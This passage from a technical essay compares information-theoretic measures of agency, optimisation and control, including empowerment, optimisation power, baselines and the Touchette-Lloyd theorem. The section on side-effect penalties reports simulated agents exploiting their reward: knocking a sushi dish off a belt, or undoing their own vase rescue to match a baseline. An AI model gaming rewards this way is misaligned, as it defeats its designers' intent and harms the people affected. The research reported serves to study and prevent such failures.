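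In a world with two states and two actions, their method found a policy with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Any deterministic policy has zero empowerment. The policy with the highest empowerment in the same world chose its actions partly at random.

A larger world had two rooms, one where every action moved the agent to a random cell and one where the agent could go wherever it chose. The agent that sought plasticity headed for the random room, where it could react to something new at every step, though its reactions made no difference. Plasticity therefore measures responsiveness, whether or not the responses are useful.

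Lucas and Precup acknowledge that their equation differs from the original definition. The equation sums one-step quantities that depend only on the latest state and action, while directed information depends on the whole history. In the two-state world, policies with the same value early in the calculation differed in total plasticity.

### Influence and getting what one wants

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares empowerment with the ability to achieve goals. A person has one of N possible goals, and a robot doesn't know which goal it is but can change what the person's actions do. The person's power depends on how likely they would be to achieve each goal if they pursued it. A third quantity, goal revelation, lies between power and empowerment. It is how much an observer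 can learn from the course of events about which goal the person is pursuing.

If no two goals can be achieved together, the three quantities form a chain:

minimum set by power ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information from actions to events ≤ empowerment

An observer can guess a person's goal by seeing which one they achieve. If people usually achieve what they pursue, the guess is usually right, so events must carry a lot of information about the goal. That information can reach events only through the person's actions, so it cannot exceed their empowerment, which measures how much their actions can influence events. If a person can achieve any of N goals with certainty, their empowerment must be at least log₂ N bits.

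The chain doesn't work in reverse, since a person can have more empowerment and yet be less able to achieve goals. In one example with four goals, seven switches and three steps, a robot can connect a person's controls either to the goals or to the switches, which have nothing to do with the goals. If it connects them to the switches, the person can flip any one switch or none at each step. That makes eight options per step and 3 × log₂ 8 = 9 bits of empowerment, but the person cannot achieve any goal. If it connects them to the goals, the person can reach any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or none, which makes 13 possible courses of events and log₂ 13 ≈ 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised the person's empowerment would choose the switches, and the difference in empowerment grows without limit as one adds switches and steps.

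Events can reveal a person's goal even if the person never achieves it. Suppose a person has one of two goals and presses the button meant to bring it about, which works 90% of the time. Events then reveal 0.9 bits about the person's goal. If someone swaps the wiring, events still reveal 0.9 bits, but the person never gets what they want. Empowerment doesn't change either, because capacity doesn't depend on which action leads to which outcome. Similarly, if Y becomes the opposite of A in the copy world, the constant agent goes from always reaching the goal to never reaching it, while its empowerment stays at 1 bit. The button example assumes that the person keeps pressing the same buttons. Someone who noticed the swap could press the other button and succeed as often as before, so the failure is partly due to the person not knowing about the swap.

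Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also simulated 1,000 random 50-state environments. The rank correlation between empowerment and the minimum set by power averaged 0.58. Empowerment and goal revelation agreed on the best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the minimum set by power agreed in 41.8%. Picking states at random would produce agreement only 2% of the time, though they compare their results to a coin flip. In these environments, states with high empowerment also tended to be good for achieving goals. But every outcome in the simulation was a possible goal, so there were no irrelevant switches to inflate empowerment.

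The minimum set by power is also informative only if there are several goals. With a single goal, the minimum is log₂ 1 = 0 bits, so an agent can be certain of getting what it wants without having any influence. In the drain world, every agent that wants only Y = 0 is certain to get it and has no influence over it.

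## What would have happened without the agent?

Optimisation means pushing the world towards preferred outcomes, so measuring it requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without the agent. To make this comparison, we replace the agent's behaviour with some other behaviour, called the baseline. Different baselines give very different answers, even in worlds that consist of a single bit.

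### Counting the better outcomes

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, proposed a measure that later work has built on. One ranks all the possible outcomes by preference and counts how many are at least as good as the one the agent reached:

Optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good as the one reached / all possible outcomes)

Reaching the second best of eight outcomes scores −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits, and reaching a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 19.9 bits. The score measures how rare success is, which may have little to do with how hard a solution is to find. A commenter on *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) points out that a random guess can be equally likely to solve a simple subtraction and a very hard logic puzzle, in which case both solutions get the same score.

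The score also depends on which outcomes are on the list. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) describes a list on which the laws of physics hold in one outcome and break in all the others. Anything that is assigned a ranking with the lawful outcome first gets an enormous score for doing nothing. If the list has 2¹⁰⁰ outcomes, even a stone with this ranking scores 100 bits. The 2012 discussion contains an early form of the same objection. If we inferred a system's goal by finding the one on which it scores highest, we would conclude that everyone wants the laws of physics to hold and is succeeding perfectly.

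The repair is to weight each outcome by its probability in the agent's absence. Let q be this baseline distribution. The score for reaching outcome y is then

Optimisation power = −log₂ q(outcomes at least as good as y)

The laws of physics hold with or without the stone, so q is 1 and the stone scores 0 bits. Yudkowsky had already allowed for this comparison by describing the quantity as the improbability of an event "in the absence of optimization", but someone still has to supply q.

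### Baselines in the one-bit worlds

The table gives the scores, in bits, of the pairings that always reach the goal Y = 0. The same agent in the same world can score anything from zero to infinity.

| Baseline | Any agent in drain | Constant in copy | Reflex in XOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes equally likely | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Random action | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Null action, A = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Null action, A = 1 | 0 | Infinite | 1 |
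| Reflex agent as reference | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Same system, averaged over starting states | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Treating both outcomes as equally likely ignores the environment's dynamics and so credits the agent with the drain's effect. The baselines that replace the agent's action all avoid this mistake, because the drain produces Y = 0 whatever action they substitute.

In the copy world, the constant agent's score depends heavily on what we substitute for its action. It scores 1 bit against a random action and 0 bits against the null action A = 0, which is the action it always takes. If the null action is A = 1 instead, the goal has zero probability under the baseline and the score is infinite. The copy world's definition doesn't determine which of the two actions counts as doing nothing.

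With a reference agent, the measure compares two agents, so the reflex agent scores 0 against itself. The reference could also be the best blind policy, to isolate the value of observing X, or a policy that picks every action equally often, which *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) uses as its standard of random chance.

*A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) describes a baseline for teams of learning agents. It averages over the actions one agent's policy might have picked while its teammates' actions stay the same. The baseline is accurate only if the agent has tried each action often enough in each state. It also gives no credit to a deterministic agent, because that agent's average action is the one it took.

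A baseline that averages over starting states still includes the agent. Comparing a run with this average of the system's usual runs measures how lucky the run's starting state was. A reliable agent reaches the goal from every starting state, so it never does better than the baseline.

The values in the table also depend on drawing X afresh for the baseline. If we instead keep X as it was, the null action A = 0 in the XOR world always reaches the goal when X = 0 and never does when X = 1. The reflex agent then scores 0 on half its steps and infinity on the other half, instead of 1 bit on each. We therefore have to specify what stays the same in the baseline as well as what replaces the agent.

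### What counts as doing nothing

Researchers who want to stop artificial agents from causing needless damage face the same choice. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that lose reward when the world departs from a baseline state, and shows how each choice of baseline can produce bad behaviour.

If the baseline is the starting state, the agent loses reward for changes it didn't cause. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent has a reason to knock the dish off the belt to stop the customer from eating it.

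If the baseline is what would have happened had the agent done nothing from the start, the sushi is safe, but the agent may undo its own work. In another simulation, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a departure from it. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt so that it breaks as it would have in the baseline.

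Krakovna and her co-authors avoid both problems by asking at every step what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. This version can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, it would also break in the baseline. They therefore simulate both courses of events further into the future. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) adds that in a chaotic environment, inaction leads to a range of possible states, so it samples many of them instead of relying on one.

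"Doing nothing" can mean that the agent is deployed but idle, or that it was never deployed. In the copy world, an idle agent still has to output a bit, and if there is no agent, the rule Y = A doesn't determine Y. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) adds a separate rule to the model for how the world changes when no agent is deployed. The paper defines performance as detrimental if it falls below what this rule would have produced.

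A robot that knocks over a vase causes an outcome below the first reference point, but not a catastrophe, so Marklund and colleagues use a second reference point to measure how bad an outcome is. This is the value of a course of events that is unrelated to human preferences and has the simplest possible distribution, such as drawing every state uniformly at random. A uniform baseline indicates how much there was to lose, though it reveals little about what an agent contributed.

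Some people doubt that any baseline can be a fact about the world. The discussion of *Towards Measures of Optimisation* includes the example of a robot that tidies a room. If the room would have been tidy with probability 1/2048 without the robot, the robot scores 11 bits. A critic objects that this probability describes somebody's beliefs, and that working out the right default distribution is "the entire problem". The reply is that one can run a controlled experiment, setting up the same messy room with and without the robot. This is a good answer to the worry about beliefs, since the result doesn't depend on what anyone expected. But the experimenter still has to decide whether to include the room's owner, who might tidy up if the robot weren't there.

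### What a better formula could achieve

MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Optimisation Measures*, asked whether some other formula would serve better. They start from a utility function u, which gives each outcome a number, and compare the probabilities of outcomes under the agent, p, with those under the baseline, q. Expected utility is the average of u under either distribution. They want a score with six formal properties:

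- Small changes in p, q or u make only small changes to the score.
- Multiplying every utility by the same positive number leaves the score alone.
- Adding the same number to every utility leaves the score alone.
- The score is zero if expected utility is the same under p and q.
- Higher expected utility under p always means a higher score.
- An agent that randomises between two plans scores the correspondingly weighted average of the plans' scores.

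The second and third properties matter because utilities have no natural unit or zero point. An informal seventh requirement is that the measure be interesting and not weird. In particular, it shouldn't be expected utility under another name.

Yudkowsky's measure lacks the first, fourth and fifth properties. The coin agent in the copy world behaves exactly like the random-action baseline, yet it scores 1 bit whenever it hits the goal, so it averages 0.5 bits. An agent with higher expected utility can also score lower. Suppose three outcomes have utilities 0, 3 and 4 and are equally likely under the baseline. An agent that always gets the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. An agent that gets the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

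The six formal properties are compatible, but together they violate the seventh requirement. By the last property, the score must be an average over outcomes of some number f attached to each outcome. By the fifth, averages of f must rank all probability distributions in the same order as averages of u. A theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern says that this is possible only if f is u multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant. The fourth property fixes the constant, which leaves

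Score = α × (expected utility under p − expected utility under q)

where α is a positive scaling factor that can depend on q and u. If Y = 0 is worth 1, Y = 1 is worth 0 and α is 1, the constant agent in the copy world scores 0.5 against a random action and the coin agent scores 0. These are sensible numbers, but they are only differences in the probability of success. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel concede that a clever choice of α might still yield something interesting.

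They also present Scott Garrabrant's proposal, which lacks the last property. It scores an agent by the smallest disturbance to the baseline that would have produced a result at least as good as the agent's, so the agent gets no credit for changes that don't improve the result. The disturbance is the KL divergence D(q‖p′), where p′ is any distribution with at least the expected utility of p. In the copy world, against a random action, an agent that reaches the goal 99% of the time scores 2.33 bits, but the constant agent scores infinity because half the time the baseline produces an outcome that the constant agent never does. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence would give the constant agent 1 bit.

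All of these formulas take q as given, so they can improve how we compare an agent with its baseline, but they can't determine which baseline to use.

### Replaying the thermostat's output

Another approach keeps the agent's behaviour and removes only its ability to respond. Suppose we simulate a room that starts at 35 °C, with a thermostat set to 25 °C. At each step, the thermostat reads the difference between the room's last temperature and the target, and the temperature then falls by k times the thermostat's last reading, with k = 0.01. We record the readings and temperatures for 1,000 steps.

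We then run the simulation twice more, each time starting with the room 0.001 degrees warmer. In the free run, the thermostat responds as usual, and the extra warmth shrinks by a factor of about 25,000. In the replayed run, the thermostat repeats its recorded output from the original simulation, and the room stays 0.001 degrees warmer than it was in that simulation. To measure how much the thermostat's responses suppressed the disturbance, we take the logarithm of the ratio between the two runs' final temperature differences from the original. Doubling k roughly doubles this logarithm, while adding an outside temperature cycle to every run leaves it unchanged.

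Suppose we flip X in the one-bit worlds. In the XOR world, the reflex agent's bit flips too, so Y stays at 0 in the free run. If the agent replays its old bit instead, Y changes to 1. No other pairing suppresses the disturbance this way. In the copy world, the reflex agent passes the flip on to Y, so its responses make things worse. This test therefore identifies the pairing closest to control, which Aₘ, A* and empowerment all failed to do.

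However, the test result doesn't depend on the agent's goal. An agent that always picked the opposite of X would hold Y at 1 and do equally well. The test also covers only small disturbances. A heater already running at full power won't respond to a slightly colder room, so it gets no credit until the room approaches the target temperature.

The test also needs someone to divide the world into an agent and its environment. If we treat the bowl's push on the ball as the agent's output and replay it after moving the ball slightly, the push no longer matches the ball's position. The ball doesn't return to its old path, so the bowl counts as a controller of the ball.

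### Bottle caps, livers and Go players

Removing part of the world and checking what gets worse can also identify the wrong thing as an agent. *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) considers definitions on which a system optimises a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or did something random. A bottle cap would then count as optimising the amount of water in its bottle, because the water would probably evaporate or spill without it, even though the cap is a rigid object that does nothing to pursue this result.

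Filan admits that the cap isn't a decisive counterexample to Yudkowsky, who also requires that calling something an optimiser predict better than a mechanical description does. A liver is harder to dismiss because it is complicated. Without his liver, Filan would be dead and his bank balance much lower, but it seems wrong to say the liver is optimising his bank balance.

The opposite error is possible too. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go well while a master stands unseen behind him, ready to take over if he plays badly or disappears. Removing Filan would improve his side's chances, so by this baseline he is optimising to lose. One commenter replies that if he cared only about his side winning, failing to step aside really would be a shortcoming. But Filan doesn't know that the master is there, and he is choosing his moves to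 win.

Filan concludes that a good definition should refer to the algorithm inside a system. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) gives such a definition, in which an optimiser searches through possibilities and picks those that do well by some objective. It uses the bottle cap as an example. People optimised the cap to hold water, but the cap itself does not search. The definition correctly excludes the cap and the liver, but it also excludes any controller that works without search, such as a thermostat or the reflex agent.

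### Optimising systems without an agent

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, and continues to do so when something disturbs it. Flint applies this definition to the system as a whole and rejects the question of which part does the optimising. Because the definition doesn't mention an agent, it doesn't require us to imagine the world without one.

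A tree qualifies because it grows back towards its full size even after someone cuts it off at the base. A capped bottle of water doesn't qualify. The water starts inside and stays inside, so the target set is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside won't return. Billiard balls don't qualify either, since nudging one changes where they all come to rest.

Flint uses the tree to argue that an optimising system often has no separate part that does the optimising. The tree's DNA does nothing without the cells around it, and damaging the copy in a single cell hardly matters, so the DNA is not such a part, though it may look like one. Flint compares asking whether the liver is the part that optimises a person's income to asking whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting.

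A drawback of Flint's definition is that the ball in the bowl qualifies, as it did under Nagel's account. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree and can say that the ball withstands only a few kinds of disturbance. *Defining optimization*, a wiki page, accepts that such systems are optimisers and reserves the word "agents" for a more interesting class. *Discovering Agents* (2022) notes that Flint's proposal does not identify which part of an optimising system is the agent. The definition also needs some way to compare the sizes of the basin and the target set, and counting configurations raises the same difficulty as counting outcomes did for Yudkowsky.

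All six pairings that always reach Y = 0 settle there and return after a single disturbance, so Flint's definition doesn't distinguish them. His idea of retargetability distinguishes them better. If a robot keeps a ball at the lowest point of a valley, changing one sign in its code may be enough to make it carry the ball to the highest point instead. Without the robot, someone would have to reshape the valley. Similarly, changing the constant agent's bit makes the copy world settle at Y = 1, and inverting the reflex agent's response does the same in the XOR world, but no change to an agent affects the drain. Someone could still rebuild the drain so that it always gives 1, so retargetability separates these worlds only if rewiring an agent counts as a smaller change than rebuilding a drain.

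## When does success show that the agent used information about its environment?

Someone who wants quiet can wear ear plugs or noise-cancelling headphones. Ear plugs follow a blind policy, because they muffle sound the same way in a library as on a building site. The headphones follow a sighted policy, because they pick up incoming sound with a microphone and play an inverted copy to cancel it. If a device lets through less noise than any blind device could, it must be responding to the noise. This suggests using the best that any blind policy could do as a baseline, which doesn't depend on choosing a particular null action.

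### The Touchette-Lloyd theorem

Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), treat control as the reduction of uncertainty. A controller that brings many possible starting states X to a few final states Y reduces the entropy from H(X) to a smaller H(Y). The theorem limits this reduction:

H(X) − H(Y) ≤ B + I(X;A)

B is the largest entropy reduction that any blind policy could achieve from any starting distribution. I(X;A) is the information that the agent's action carries about the starting state. Each bit of this information can therefore remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what a blind policy could remove. Rearranging gives a minimum for the information:

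I(X;A) ≥ H(X) − H(Y) − B

The right-hand side doesn't require a record of the agent's actions, so someone who knows the environment's dynamics and sees how much its entropy fell can work out that the agent must have had some information about the environment.

The original proof embeds the agent and its environment in a larger closed system whose total entropy stays constant. Touchette and Lloyd's 2004 paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, gives a simpler proof in five steps.

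1. Take only the occasions on which the agent chose a particular action a. On these occasions, the starting states have the distribution P(X | A = a). The environment responds exactly as it would to a blind policy that always picks a, starting from that distribution.
2. By the definition of B, no blind policy removes more than B bits from any starting distribution. So H(X | A = a) − H(Y | A = a) ≤ B.
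3. Averaging over the agent's actions gives H(Y | A) ≥ H(X | A) − B.
4. Knowing the action cannot increase the average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(Y) ≥ H(Y | A) and therefore H(Y) ≥ H(X | A) − B.
5. Subtracting both sides from H(X) gives H(X) − H(Y) ≤ H(X) − H(X | A) + B. Since H(X) − H(X | A) is I(X;A), this is the theorem.

The most important step is the first, which treats a sighted policy as a collection of blind policies, each working on the states for which the agent selects it.

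### Guessing a five-bit string

A guessing game illustrates the theorem. A computer picks one of the 32 five-bit strings at random, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

A player who sees nothing can do no better than to enter a fixed string such as 11111. The output is then 00000 if the computer picked 00000 or 11111, and each of the other 30 strings keeps its probability of 1/32. The entropy falls only from 5 bits to 4.94. A player who sees the first one or more bits can copy them and guess 1 for the rest.

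| Bits seen | Output entropy | Entropy reduction | Information the theorem guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.94 | 0.06 | None |
| 1 | 4.85 | 0.15 | None |
| 2 | 4.64 | 0.36 | None |
| 3 | 4.11 | 0.89 | None |
| 4 | 2.83 | 2.17 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

B is 1 bit, more than the 0.06-bit reduction that the blind player achieves, because B covers every starting distribution, including ones that the computer never uses. Suppose the computer picked only 11111 or 00000, with equal probability. A player who always enters 11111 would then get 00000 every time, which removes 1 bit. No blind policy can remove more, because a fixed guess merges only two strings into one and leaves the others unchanged. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing about a player who sees three bits or fewer.

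The theorem would be false if B were the best blind result from the actual starting distribution alone. Suppose we change the game so that a wrong guess produces a random string other than 00000, and the computer picks between two strings with equal probability. A player who sees the string always matches it, which removes 1 bit of entropy using 1 bit of information. The best blind player matches it half the time and raises the entropy by 2.48 bits, because wrong guesses scatter the output. If B were −2.48, the theorem would limit the sighted player to removing −2.48 + 1 = −1.48 bits, but that player removes 1 bit. When every starting distribution is allowed, B is 0, because a blind player who faces a single known string can match it every time. The theorem then gives a limit of 1 bit, which the sighted player reaches.

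The theorem can guarantee much less information than the agent has. A player who sees four bits has 4 bits of information about the string, but the theorem guarantees only 1.17. Part of the gap comes from step 4 of the proof, which discards the information that the action carries about the outcome. Keeping it raises the guarantee to 3.06 bits, but requires a record of the player's actions. Testing the player on a different starting distribution can also raise the guarantee. If the computer picks only strings ending in 1, the same player always guesses correctly and removes 4 bits, so the guarantee is 3 bits. In the version where wrong guesses scatter the output, the guarantee is the full 4 bits. In general, success reveals more about an agent in environments where a blind policy can achieve less.

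### Which of the one-bit worlds require information?

The theorem distinguishes between the pairings that always reach Y = 0 in the one-bit worlds. X is a fair bit in these worlds, so each of these pairings removes 1 bit of entropy.

| Pairing | B | Information guaranteed | Actual I(X;A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent in drain | 1 | 0 | 1 for the reflex agent, 0 for the others |
| Constant in copy | 1 | 0 | 0 |
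| Reflex in XOR | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the drain world, any blind policy removes the whole bit of X's entropy, as does the constant agent in the copy world, so success in these worlds is no evidence that the agent knows anything about X. But in the XOR world, each fixed action either leaves X unchanged or flips it, and neither reduces its entropy. The reflex agent's success there therefore shows that its action carries 1 bit of information about X. Touchette and Lloyd use this world as their main example and call it the controlled-NOT gate.

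The reflex agent produces the same record in the drain and XOR worlds, so we can use the theorem to tell the two worlds apart only because computing B requires knowing what every action would do.

The two worlds also differ in where the lost uncertainty goes. At the smallest scale, the laws of physics never merge two states into one, so uncertainty that leaves one part of the world must remain somewhere. Daniel C, on the Alignment Forum, lists three ways for an agent to reduce the entropy of part of its environment: release waste heat into the surroundings, absorb the uncertainty into its own memory by measuring, or use information it already has. In the XOR world, the reflex agent's action still equals X after Y has become 0, so the action preserves a record of the starting state. A physical drain would have to pass that record to its surroundings, as a bowl does when friction turns a marble's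 motion into heat.

The third of these ways shows that an agent can have information about X without observing X. The agent could act on last week's forecast, or share a hidden cause with its environment. The theorem requires only a statistical link between X and A, so it does not show that the agent has a sensor.

### Information can be useless or misused

The theorem gives the minimum information an agent needs, but having that much doesn't guarantee success. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five bits and enters the opposite of each has 5 bits of information but removes no entropy, and does worse than a blind player because the entry never matches the string.

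Agents can also waste information in less obvious ways. Touchette and Lloyd consider a controller that measures an error and subtracts the measurement from it. If the error is equally likely to be anywhere in a 16-degree range, and the measurement identifies which 2-degree interval contains it, the measurement carries log₂(16/2) = 3 bits. Subtracting the interval's midpoint leaves a 2-degree range, so the controller removes exactly 3 bits of entropy. If the error and the measurement noise instead have bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions with the same spread, the measurement carries half a bit, but subtracting it removes no entropy, because it replaces the original error with noise of the same size. Subtracting half the measurement removes half a bit, which is the most the theorem allows.

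In a chaotic system, a controller needs information just to keep uncertainty from growing. If small uncertainties double at every step whatever a blind controller does, B is −1 bit per step. A controller then needs at least 1 bit of new information per step to keep the uncertainty constant, and more to reduce it.

Low entropy is also a poor measure of whether an agent reaches its goal. In the XOR world, the agent that always picks the opposite of X removes one bit of entropy and has one bit of information, like the reflex agent, but it never reaches the goal. Some goals even require high entropy. A good rock-paper-scissors player wants an unpredictable sequence of moves, but under the theorem that unpredictability counts as a failure of control.

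Replacing entropy with expected utility and keeping the rest of the theorem doesn't work, because B covers every starting distribution. Suppose an agent has to enter a password. In one starting distribution, only one password is possible, and a blind policy that always enters it succeeds every time. No sighted agent can do better, so the agent's success could never exceed the baseline, however much it knew. The same problem arises with any utility function, because an average improvement cannot exceed the improvement from the most favourable combination of state and action.

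According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to the wider class of convex cost functions. A 2026 generalisation changes the baseline as well as the measure of success.

### Replacing low entropy with a goal

The 2026 version describes the goal as a probability distribution G over outcomes. If the agent should always produce Y = 0, for example, G gives that outcome a probability of 1. An agent's loss is the average KL divergence from the goal to the outcomes that the agent actually produces in each state:

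Loss = average over X of D(G ‖ P(Y | X))

The baseline is a policy that sees only part of the environment's state. Call this part Z. It could be the season when X is the weather, or nothing at all. To construct the baseline, we take the agent's own policy and hide everything except Z from it. This "blurred" policy picks each action as often as the agent does for a given value of Z, but otherwise ignores X. The theorem is then

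I(X;A | Z) ≥ Loss(blurred) − Loss(agent) − c√Loss(agent)

The left-hand side is the information the agent's action carries about X beyond what Z provides. The last term is a correction, in which c depends on how much X can vary once Z is known. If everything is measured in bits, c can be 0.59r + 1.25, where r is the root mean square of log₂ P(X | Z).

The reasoning is simplest for an agent that meets its goal exactly, because its loss is zero and the blurred policy's loss is the divergence between the two policies' outcomes. Passing two policies through the same environment cannot make them easier to tell apart, so this divergence is no greater than the divergence between the policies themselves, which on average equals I(X;A | Z). If the agent misses its goal slightly, the probabilities of its outcomes differ slightly from those in the goal, and the correction accounts for the difference.

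The theorem also holds if we replace the blurred policy's loss with the lowest loss achievable by any policy whose only input is Z, since the blurred policy is one of these. The resulting guarantee doesn't require knowing in detail how the agent behaves. Unlike B, this baseline uses the environment's actual starting distribution.

### Umbrellas and repairs

Suppose it rains on half of all days, and someone succeeds if they go out with an umbrella when it is raining or without one when it isn't. Staying at home also counts as a failure. We observe that they succeed 99% of the time on both rainy and dry days.

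The Touchette-Lloyd theorem does not guarantee that the person used any information here. The weather has 1 bit of entropy and the outcome, success or failure, has 0.08 bits, so the person removes 0.92 bits. But a blind policy of always staying at home fails every time, so it removes the whole bit, more than the person does. B is therefore 1 bit, and the minimum information is 0.92 − 1 = −0.08 bits.

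In the newer theorem, staying at home has an infinite loss because it never succeeds. Always taking the umbrella does too, because it never succeeds on dry days. The best policy for someone who can't see the weather is to toss a coin each day to decide whether to take the umbrella, which has a loss of 1 bit. The person's loss is −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits. Z is uninformative here, so r is 1 and c is 1.84, which makes the correction 0.22 bits. The person's choices must therefore carry at least 1 − 0.0145 − 0.22 ≈ 0.76 bits of information about the weather. A direct calculation for this case gives a minimum of 0.92 bits.

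The correction grows quickly as the agent becomes less reliable. With this value of c, the guarantee disappears if the person succeeds 87% of the time or less, even though succeeding 87% of the time in both kinds of weather still requires at least 0.44 bits.

The difference between the two theorems can be large even for a perfect agent. For example, a technician might look after a service with six equally likely faults and five possible repairs. One repair fixes either of two faults, and each of the others fixes a different one of the remaining four. The technician always picks the right repair.

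By the older theorem, the technician removes log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits of entropy, since six possible faults lead to a single outcome. But suppose a blind technician always tries a repair that fixes only one fault, and the service has one of the other five. The service stays broken every time, which removes log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The older theorem therefore guarantees only 2.58 − 2.32 = 0.26 bits of information, because reliable failure counts as control.

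For the newer theorem, we need the lowest loss that a technician who can't see the fault could achieve. An iterative method finds it:

1. Start with all five repairs equally likely.
2. For each fault, divide its probability among the repairs that fix it, in proportion to how likely each repair currently is.
3. Add up the shares that each repair receives, and use the totals as the new probabilities.
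4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

In this example, one round is enough. The repair that fixes two faults gets a probability of 1/3 and the others get 1/6 each, for a loss of 2.25 bits. The real technician's loss is zero, so no correction is needed. Their choices must therefore carry at least 2.25 bits of information about the fault, and they carry exactly that much. In harder cases, the loss after n rounds is within log₂(number of actions)/n bits of the lowest possible loss, if every desired outcome has some action that can produce it. With five actions, 100 rounds bring it to within 0.03 bits.

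In the one-bit worlds, the newer theorem gives the same guarantees as the older one for the pairings that always reach Y = 0, but not for the agent that always picks the opposite of X in the XOR world. This agent has a full bit of information, yet the newer theorem guarantees nothing about it because the agent's loss is infinite. The newer theorem detects information only when it serves the stated goal, so someone has to specify the goal as well as what the baseline may see.

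### Good regulators

An older and more famous result, Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem (1970), appears to go further. People often summarize it as a proof that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. In the theorem, a regulator observes the system's state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine an outcome. A regulator is good if it makes the outcome's entropy as low as possible and doesn't choose at random between actions with the same result.

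Conant and Ashby proved that a good regulator always responds to the same state with the same action. If it chose at random between two actions with different results, it could lower the entropy of the outcome by always choosing one of them. They interpreted this fixed mapping from states to actions as a model of the system. But the mapping can be constant. In the copy world, the constant agent is a good regulator because its outcome has zero entropy and it never acts at random, yet it has no information about X. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism and conclude that a deterministic policy is not meaningful evidence of a model.

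*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends the result to regulators that observe only part of the system and to environments with randomness. A good regulator then takes the same action for any two observations that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. For instance, if two test results imply the same probabilities for every disease, a good doctor prescribes the same treatment for both. John Wentworth had already proved a similar theorem for regulators that maximise expected utility.

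These versions come closer to what people mean by a model, because the regulator behaves as if it worked out the probabilities and then acted on them. However, they concern only behaviour, so a lookup table that lists an action for every observation would satisfy the theorem without calculating any probabilities. The constant agent in the copy world still satisfies it. In the discussion of the generalisation, a critic adds that a room thermostat regulates temperature without modelling anything, and that the theorem doesn't apply to such control systems. The generalisation's author accepts that the setup is a toy model and defends it as a way to study optimisation.

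The Touchette-Lloyd theorem is more informative than the good regulator theorem in that it gives a number of bits, which is zero when a constant action would be enough.

### Knowing the state and knowing the dynamics

The information discussed so far is about the environment's present state, but an agent might also have information about the environment's dynamics, P(Y | X, A). The reflex agent's behaviour carries a full bit of information about X at every step, but this doesn't mean the agent could predict what would happen if it acted differently.

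Richens and colleagues prove that some kinds of success do require information about the dynamics. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each consisting of up to n subgoals in sequence. For every goal, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest probability possible. From such an agent's choices alone, one can estimate the probability P of any transition in the environment, with an error of at most

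√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a transition happens half the time. If the agent is perfect at goals with up to 51 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best possible agent gives the same bound if it does so on goals with up to 101 subgoals.

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Similarly, one could test whether a gambler knows how biased a coin is by asking them to bet on whether 100 tosses will produce more than k heads, for different values of k. If they switch from betting yes to betting no at around k = 70, they are treating the coin as one that lands heads about 70% of the time. Because the agent's success is close to the best possible, its choices must reflect the true probabilities.

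The result depends on goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve with its next action, it may be impossible to learn anything about the transition probabilities from its choices. In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, their method recovered the dynamics with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals.

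The theorem assumes that the agent sees the environment's full state. It shows that the agent's policy contains enough information to reconstruct the dynamics, but not that the agent uses this information to plan.

An observer learns much less from success at a single goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an observer who treats all possible dynamics as equally likely and then sees a policy that is optimal for some reward. An environment with n states and m actions allows mⁿ deterministic policies. The observer has no reason to favour any action over another, so each policy is equally likely to be the optimal one, and seeing the optimal policy provides n log₂ m bits about the dynamics. With ten states and four actions, this is 20 bits. Describing the dynamics exactly would usually require infinitely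 many bits, because transition probabilities can have any value between 0 and 1.

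## How can goal-directedness be measured?

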